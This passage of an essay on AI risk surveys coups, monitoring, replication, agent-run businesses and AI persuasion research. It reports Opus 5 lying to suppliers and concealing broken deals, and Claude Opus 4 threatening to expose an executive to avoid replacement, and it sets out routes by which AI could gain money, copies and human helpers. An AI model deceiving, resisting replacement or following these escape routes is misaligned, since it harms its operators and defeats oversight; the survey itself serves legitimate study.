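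The AI in such a coup doesn't need a misaligned goal, because the harmful goal would be the user's. But the danger does depend on the AI being highly capable. Davidson and his colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power.

A coup of this kind could also turn into a takeover by the AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong edition of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their systems with the means to seize power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had goals of their own, they might keep that power for themselves.

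Davidson and his colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They recommend that governments oversee AI companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Using several providers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in one company's product. It would protect less against a head of state who could give orders to all of them, so protection in that case depends more on laws about what governments may do with AI.

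### Preventing misalignment and preventing misuse

Sharing advanced AI with more groups makes it harder for one of them to dominate the rest, but it also means more people could misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a similar tension in making AI do what people want. They consider future AI agents that are much better than humans at virtually every intellectual task. Such an agent may seize power if it is misaligned, but if it reliably pursues its user's goals, it gives a malicious user a tool of unprecedented power.

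The furniture maker's assistant faces a small version of the problem if the finance director tells it to pay company money into his private account. An assistant that always obeys him will help him steal. If it refuses because it trusts its own judgement over his, it may also refuse a legitimate order that it has misunderstood. As a compromise, the assistant could refuse to make the payment and report the order to the company's board, but do nothing to stop the company from changing or removing the assistant. This works only if the board is honest, and a head of state planning a coup might not answer to any such body.

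Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma can be escaped in principle, since some methods could reduce misalignment without making misuse easier. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly do make misuse easier. They therefore want developers to combine alignment with methods that limit what a system can do even if it is misaligned, and they regard good governance as essential.

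The dilemma would be less severe if misaligned systems had little reason to seek extreme power. How much reason they have depends on whether their goals have a limit, as with the system calculating digits of π. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think commercial incentives favour systems with open-ended goals. If they are right, developers could still reduce the danger by giving systems limited tasks, but would have to give up some profit.

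### Narrow permissions

Stix and her colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Their example is an assistant that reads and answers a person's email, with proposed access to the email system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files.

They first remove permissions the assistant does not need. It can answer messages without the internet, and it can archive old messages instead of deleting them, so the user can recover anything it removes by mistake. They then narrow the remaining permissions. The assistant might see only the conversation it is answering and only the free and busy times in the calendar. It might attach files only from a folder the user has filled, or need approval before sending anything.

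These limits work whatever the cause of the trouble. An assistant that cannot open the user's tax records cannot leak them, whether because of a misaligned goal, an ordinary fault or an outsider's trick. The software must enforce the limits, however, since an instruction alone did not protect the deleted Replit database.

The same limits make an assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that sees only one conversation cannot remind its user of a promise made in another. Stix and her colleagues expect people to loosen these limits as AI improves. They also warn that future systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or may find ways around the limits, for example by breaking into other computer systems.

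They conclude that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. They compare every deployment after that point to a roll of the dice, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Repeated risks do not necessarily make disaster nearly certain. A constant 1% risk each year would add up to about 63% over a century, but if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. The likelihood of disaster therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI systems gain capability and access.

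### Human approval of irreversible acts

Developers could require an AI system to get approval only for actions that people can't undo. This would save a lot of work. If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day and each review took two minutes, checking all of them would require about 42 people working eight-hour days. If only 1% of the actions were irreversible, one person could check those in under three and a half hours.

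But somebody has to decide which actions belong in that 1%. Sending money abroad may be an obvious case. Adding a supplier to a list is easy to undo, but the payments that follow may not be. A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result, such as when a company gradually stops training anyone who could do its assistant's job.

Even skilled reviewers struggle with the volume of work. Human review has become the bottleneck as Claude has written more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August 2026, the company ran about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and that month blocked roughly 21,000 of more than one billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags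 about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most urgent cases.

This arrangement may be safer than asking people to approve everything, since tired reviewers miss mistakes. But software then does most of the approving as well as most of the acting. The arrangement's value depends on whether the monitors share the agents' weaknesses and whether the 50 cases that reach people are the ones that most need human review. The number of blocked actions doesn't show either, because it leaves out harmful actions that the monitors failed to recognise.

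### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose withholding agency from AI. One part of their "Scientist AI" would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities, so the system would not confidently pick one theory when several fit the data. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

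*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online post, objects that the answers themselves could be dangerous. Somebody might ask how to cure cancer, and the system might correctly answer that the best way is to build an AI agent to do it. The answer does nothing until a person acts on it, so people have a chance to stop, but this safeguard is much weaker if they don't understand the plan well enough to judge it.

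A programmer could also turn the predictor into an agent with a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Ask the system which action is most likely to achieve a certain goal.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Tell the system what happened.
4. Ask again.

A programmer can connect a predictor, which does not choose or act on its own, to a program that does both, without retraining the predictor. If being switched off would prevent the system from reaching its goal, the predictor's accurate answer might be to stop people from switching the system off. The programmer still has to provide the goal and the means to act, so this danger is closer to misuse than to a system developing a harmful goal in training. A non-agentic design could therefore reduce the risk of accidental misalignment, but its developers would have to control who could use it and what they connected it to.

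The same post argues that a system that cannot act will be a poor scientist. Data may show that two things occur together without showing whether one causes the other, and an experiment is often the best way to find out. A commenter replied that other clues help, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they call something a cause. The writer answered that a system limited to such clues would only be indexing existing knowledge.

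That claim is too strong, because astronomers have learned what makes stars shine without experimenting on them, and a Scientist AI could suggest experiments for people to carry out. But waiting for people to run them takes time, and the writer expects developers who use this approach to stay behind those who let their systems explore.

### Competitive pressure

Every proposal to withhold power from AI faces competitive pressure, because a company that limits its AI may lose business to one that does not. Kulveit and his colleagues think firms with strict human oversight could eventually become uncompetitive.

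The evidence for such strong pressure is still mixed. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, although more organisations were scaling it. The 6% who reported the largest benefits were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. But this group contains only 92 people, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that their organisations also differed in other ways, such as redesigning their work around AI, so the agents may not have caused their success.

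Competition does not always eliminate safeguards that cause delays. Many businesses require two people to approve a large payment, and they keep the rule because a single fraud could cost far more than the delays. Laws and insurance contracts can require similar checks of every firm in an industry, so that careful firms are not at a disadvantage. This is harder between countries because no regulator has authority over all of them. An army that waits for human approval may also fear an opponent whose weapons act without it.

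## Money, computing power and copies

An AI system that people have given little power could try to buy more. Money is useful for almost any goal, and a system without a body can use it to pay people to do physical work. Computing power is useful to AI in a way it isn't to people. A company that needs another engineer has to find one or wait years for one to qualify, but with spare chips it can start another copy of a trained model in minutes. It can also use the chips to train a better model.

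The supply of AI labour is growing very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the amount needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Together, these trends are equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in computing power each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

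### How many copies could run?

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being more intelligent than people. His estimate in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* rests on four assumptions:

1. Around 2036, developers build a system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
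2. Training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations.
3. Running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second.
4. Its developer then spends as much computation on running copies as it spent on training.

Dividing 10<sup>30</sup> by 10<sup>14</sup> gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training took only three months, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, but those copies would use the same total computation in three months.

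Karnofsky based the second and third figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain to estimate what such a system would require. He chose figures that fit an early arrival date and says her central assumptions would give even more copies.

Current training runs use far fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> calculations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train Grok 4 in 2025. Another year of 4.5-fold growth would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

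| | Training run | Running one copy, per second | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 300 million |
| A 2026 training run, same running cost | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 600,000 |
| A 2026 training run, cheaper copies | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 6 million |

The last row assumes a model that does 10<sup>12</sup> calculations for each token (a word or part of a word) and produces ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people speak. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, based on the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. He adds that each copy could work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies would then do the work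 of 10 to 100 million people, except where they had to wait for other software or the physical world.

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that estimates of training computation since 2024 are uncertain. They also cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a company may be able to run many more copies than its largest training run suggests. But chips often run far below their maximum speed when generating text. Additional copies also aren't all equally useful, because they share the same blind spots, and if one fails at a task, the others may fail too.

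### Earning, buying and improving

Karnofsky expects AI systems to earn money, use it to rent or buy more hardware, and so increase their numbers to billions. The cycle has four steps:

1. The system does work that somebody pays for.
2. It spends the money on computing power.
3. It uses the computing power to run more copies or develop a better model.
4. The additional or better workers earn more.

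Suppose a copy of an AI costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $15,000. If its operator spends all the income on running more copies, their number grows by 50% a year, and 100 copies become almost 6,000 in ten years. But copies doing the same work compete for the same customers. Once competition pushes earnings down to $10,000 a year per copy, growth stops unless the copies become cheaper to run or learn to do more valuable work.

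Improving an AI model can be worth as much as running many more copies of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. A formula for AI labour by Cunningham and fellow economists implies that one extra ECI point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies, and that ten extra points would be equivalent to having 4.5 to 20 times as many. The range comes from older studies of different tasks, so it is only a rough guide.

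AI companies already run this cycle, with people controlling the money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still pay for most of their spending. The cycle could therefore slow if investors lost confidence, even if the models kept improving. The gains go to the owners, as Grace expects of AI work in general. A system would therefore have to gain control of some of the money or chips to run the cycle for its own purposes.

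### Bostrom's relation and Benthall's objection

How fast the third step could go depends on how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Bostrom expresses this as

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, weighted by the skill of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does the work itself, optimisation power rises as the system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence then grows exponentially.

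Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is only linear. The table shows how much growth depends on recalcitrance, assuming that intelligence starts at 1, optimisation power equals intelligence, and nobody else helps.

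| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 10 units of time |
|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/*I*) | Infinite after 1 unit |
| Stays at 1 | About 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence (√*I*) | 36 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (*I*) | 11 |

The infinite result means the formula breaks down, since no physical system could follow it for long. A deeper problem is that intelligence has no agreed unit, so growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on another that uses the logarithm of the first. A steady rise in ECI points looks linear, but the same trend is exponential if capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI, as Cunningham and colleagues define it. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than what a system can do at each point on it.

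Benthall also asks how much a system could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He models it as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and revises it as data arrive. Such a reasoner can improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy:** it can calculate the revised probabilities more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** it can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
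- **Prior:** it has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs without using data.
- **Data:** it can learn from better data, but it has to get them from the world outside.

Benthall concludes that a system would soon need more hardware and data, and that people concerned about AI would do better to focus on policy on who can access and store data. He does not claim to have ruled out an intelligence explosion.

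The limits Benthall describes are real but may be a long way off. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Benthall's argument also makes access to chips, money and data more important to the case for catastrophe, because a system would depend more on these outside resources if it can't become much more intelligent by rewriting itself.

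### Does AI-driven research sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues replace recalcitrance with quantities that AI companies could measure. In their model, AI would keep accelerating its own progress when the product of three numbers is greater than 1, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining number is how much each extra ECI point increases research effort. It would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

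The actual gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

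Even 9% is probably too high, since it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity and treats all research as work that Claude can speed up. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

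Bottlenecks could stop it even after it passed the threshold. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Research may also depend on experiments that need more chips.

A loop could also produce systems that are excellent at AI research but no better at persuasion or military strategy. Success at optimising a program is easier to check than success in a negotiation, so AI may improve much faster at optimising programs. The calculation also leaves out the cycle of earning money and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues include that cycle in their theory, but do not yet have the data to estimate its strength.

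### Can AI systems make money?

Researchers have tested this by putting AI agents in charge of small businesses. Backlund and Petersson (2025) chose a simulated vending machine for *Vending-Bench* because each task is simple but the agent has to keep doing the tasks well for a long time. They also noted that the ability to acquire capital could be dangerous. According to The Decoder, an agent started with $500, paid $2 a day and had about 2,000 interactions per run. Early models often did well for a while and then failed.

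A harder version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives Opus 5's average final balance as $11,182, a record at the time and about 18% of the human estimate. The comparison is approximate because TechRepublic describes Opus 5's business as competitive, while the human estimate is for the standard test.

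Opus 5 made some of its money dishonestly. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers. TechFeed reports that when Andon Labs ran it against other models, Opus 5 broke agreements with them 11 times, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice and Kimi K3, another rival, did so once. Opus 5 did not disclose for a week that it had broken an agreement with Kimi K3. It also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices. Its assigned goal was to make money, so this is better evidence of what a system will do to reach a goal than of which goals it has. Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than several earlier Claude models but made less money.

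*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan, chose from 1,372 products and paid 35 yuan for each visit to restock a machine. Shi and colleagues based customer demand on sales records from real machines, and compared the agents with a conventional program that orders and sets prices by fixed rules.

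| Manager | Final assets (yuan) | Assets gained per dollar spent on running the model (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 | Not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 1,920 |

Every agent made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules. Some of the others' mistakes were elementary. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse, and DeepSeek's agent once paid for a visit to add only four items to a machine. Most agents' profits also grew more slowly later in the test. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model had only three runs, all in a single simulated world.

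The cost of running the model is also a minor obstacle for a business like this. GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 269,000 yuan, or nearly $40,000, using about $240 worth of computation. But Shi and colleagues supplied the machines, the warehouse and the customers. More copies of the model would not have earned much more without more machines.

Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office to test whether AI could manage and acquire economic resources. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and Anthropic arranged for people at Andon Labs to do the physical work for an hourly fee. The shop lost money in its first phase, partly because Claude gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Newer models did better in a second phase, with far fewer loss-making weeks.

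A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* went worse. Futurism reports that the AI started with $1,000 and ruined the business after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By August 2025, seven real machines run by AI had made more than $14,000 in total sales, before expenses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

These tests show that AI agents can make money when somebody sets up a business for them. They provide much less evidence that an agent could start with nothing, find its own customers and keep the proceeds.

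### Could a system copy itself?

To run the cycle outside its owner's control, a system would also need copies of itself on other computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, studied the skills this would take. Its paper, *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), running the copy on new hardware and keeping it running. The researchers tested five models on 86 tasks, sorted into 20 groups, and used simulated services where real ones would have been unsafe or illegal.

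The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups when the researchers used only the hardest tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weakly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

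Allowing ten attempts makes the results look stronger than they would be in practice. If attempts are independent, a system with only about a 7% chance of success per attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and a real bank or cloud provider might block its account long before the tenth. The chances of completing each stage of a plan also multiply, so a system with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

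Models have improved quickly at the separate skills that replication requires. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models in 2025. The institute still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. This fits with Uuk and colleagues' view, as they called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative".

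### What stands in the way

Identity checks stopped many of the models in *RepliBench*, and they would also make it hard for a system to open a bank account or keep its earnings. They are much less effective if a person helps. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent servers without appearing in person, and that human allies could hold accounts and property on a system's behalf. The authorities would then see an ordinary business with a human owner.

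Chips are a bigger obstacle to building better models than to running copies. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Few companies have that many, and the chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A few copies may need only one rented server, so a system that escaped its owner's control might copy itself long before it could improve itself. Chips may become less of an obstacle, because the world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

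Restricting the use of advanced AI might not help. Karnofsky worries that if people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's hardware, the rest would be available to any system that could buy or break into it. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's comparison of this unused hardware to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

The cost of running each copy depends on how many share a server. Suppose a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. Opus 5's simulated profit of roughly $10,700 would pay for about 22 days of rental. But if the server could run 50 copies, each would need to earn only about $3,500 a year to cover the rent. Copies of a capable system could plausibly earn that much, provided they found enough work for all 50 without attracting attention.

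Owners can also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder AI systems, but thinks a large population of them would find somewhere safe to operate, with the help of human allies or by deceiving the company that runs them. His reply assumes that the systems are already numerous, share a hostile goal and cooperate. A single system caught diverting money from its owner would have none of these advantages, and its owner could cut off its access the same day.

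## Influence over people

The owner of an AI system can switch it off, but the system might persuade them not to. People already control money, institutions and machines, so a system that could influence the right people might not need to control these things directly. For example, an accountant could make payments for it, and a technician could do its physical work.

### Six channels

A system could influence people in at least six ways, and each has its own weaknesses.

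| Channel | What the system needs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | Good arguments and somebody's attention | Other people who check the arguments |
| Paying | Money and a way to send it | Bank records, or wealth the person can't explain |
| Deceiving | A believable story that stays consistent | A call to the person the system is imitating |
| Threatening | Something the victim fears, and a credible way to make it happen | A victim who goes to the police |
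| Advising | Access to someone who decides, and a record of good advice | A second adviser, or results that don't fit the advice |
| Building trust | Time, memory and regular contact | Friends who ask questions, or a request to meet |

People whom the system deceives may think they are doing their job, whereas someone who takes a bribe usually knows it is wrong and has to keep it secret. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate senior colleagues. He had doubted the first message, but the call convinced him. He discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office. Doing so before the transfer would have prevented it.

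A threat gives the victim a reason to keep quiet, but also a reason to get rid of whoever made it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair. A real executive could still have asked a colleague to disconnect the model.

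Advice is probably the hardest form of influence to notice. An adviser who shows a minister three options can change the decision by leaving out a fourth, without saying anything false. The adviser needs no formal authority if the minister relies on the list.

Researchers have studied persuasion much more than the other channels, partly because they can measure it with an ordinary survey.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

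*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Their opinions moved an average of about 9 points towards the AI's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 16 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed about 40% of the original effect.

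The models were most persuasive when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence, rather than to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were false, compared with 16% on average, but falsehood itself did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

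Persuasion does not require the largest models either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most convincing. Using it raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching that of a version of GPT-4o.

Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, in a series of experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, about one of ten British policy issues, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and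 competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
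| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the different groups of human persuaders.

Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that current systems persuade people by some special means. The result is still concerning, because even with these limits the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and an operator can run thousands of copies.

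The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A shift of two points could still matter in a close election, but someone who needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

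The 2026 paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* criticises this field for concentrating on public policy and on people in the US and UK. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. The human persuaders were strangers to them, and a friend or a trusted doctor might have done better.

### From opinions to actions

The last of the 2026 experiments measured donations of real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. The 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, or had an unrelated chat, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had the unrelated chat, those who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who spoke to Claude gave about 21 pence more. When the researchers offered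 participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect more signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The conversations also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. An AI that needed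 people's help might therefore get more of it by approaching those who already partly agreed with it than by trying to convert its opponents.

The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI persuading people to do much more than sign a petition. The AI might need an engineer to copy its weights to an outside server, or an official to ignore a warning, and then to say nothing about it for months. Signing a petition and giving 21 pence to charity are legal and respectable, and cost little or nothing, whereas the engineer would risk their career and perhaps prison. It also matters more that the effects of persuasion fade when someone has to keep a secret. A charity keeps its donation even if the donor later forgets why they gave it, but an accomplice who changes their mind can go to the police.

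Fraud provides better evidence about people acting against their own interests. In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone by text and then talk them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so strangers using little more than text messages can already get some people to ruin themselves financially.

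The researchers then tested whether an AI could build the trust that these scams depend on. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent only about ten people and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one of them. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, probably less skilled than a professional scammer. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week. The AI forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself to another twice, but people accepted its excuses.

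According to the insiders, gangs leave the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, to their most skilled people. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even as AI takes over the earlier stages, where 87% of the staff worked at one operation they examined. But even the victims of these scams think they are making a good investment with a friend's help. Few experiments provide evidence on whether an AI could get someone to knowingly betray an employer.

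### The sceptical case

Persuasion works only on people who are paying attention, and attention is hard to get. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a video of a teacher moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

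The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They showed 8,253 social media users an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, and only 73 sent at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each vote it won, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that videos keep only 1% of their effect outside a survey and that chatbots keep all of it. The median guess for videos among the 12 experts they consulted was 14%. Using that figure would cut the estimated cost of video advertising to about $7 a vote, so their results may support the sceptics more than their headline estimate suggests.

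The newer models in the 2026 experiments were more persuasive than live human persuaders, but those experiments also paid people to take part, so they don't show that an AI could get people's attention in the first place. However, hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, and a chatbot wouldn't need to advertise to get their attention.

Another objection is that rival campaigns can both use AI, so much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then move to the companies that supply the AI, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. Competition would also protect people less if the rival systems shared a misaligned goal.

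Distrust of AI has so far been a weak defence. In the immigration experiment, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that labels on AI-generated content do little to reduce manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are deceived as easily as others. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reported a more hopeful result. It tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training, which reduced by 42% the odds that an AI would persuade them. If an AI would otherwise have persuaded half of them, it would persuade about 37% after the exercise. The result only just reached statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating.

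Verification is a stronger defence because it works however convincing the system is. A bank employee who always calls back on a known number does not have to judge whether a voice is real. Institutions developed rules like this to stop human fraudsters, and the rules also protect against AI, provided that people follow them even when a request seems urgent and seems to come from someone important.

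### Many attempts and a few insiders

A system that wanted helpers would not have to persuade most people. It could approach a very large number and keep the few who agreed. But each approach also creates a possible witness. Suppose one approach in 10,000 wins a helper, and one in 100 leads somebody to report it. The chance of finding a helper before the first report is then

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1%.

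Making more attempts does not improve this chance, because reports increase in proportion to helpers. Much depends on how quickly anyone reacts to the reports. If the authorities did nothing until they had received 100, the system could expect to have found one helper by then. Online fraud is a discouraging precedent, since Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting.

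A system could also reduce the number of reports by making its real request only to people who seemed likely to accept. Scammers already screen people this way. They begin with questions about a person's job, family and daily routine, which seem too harmless to report, and drop anyone who looks unpromising.

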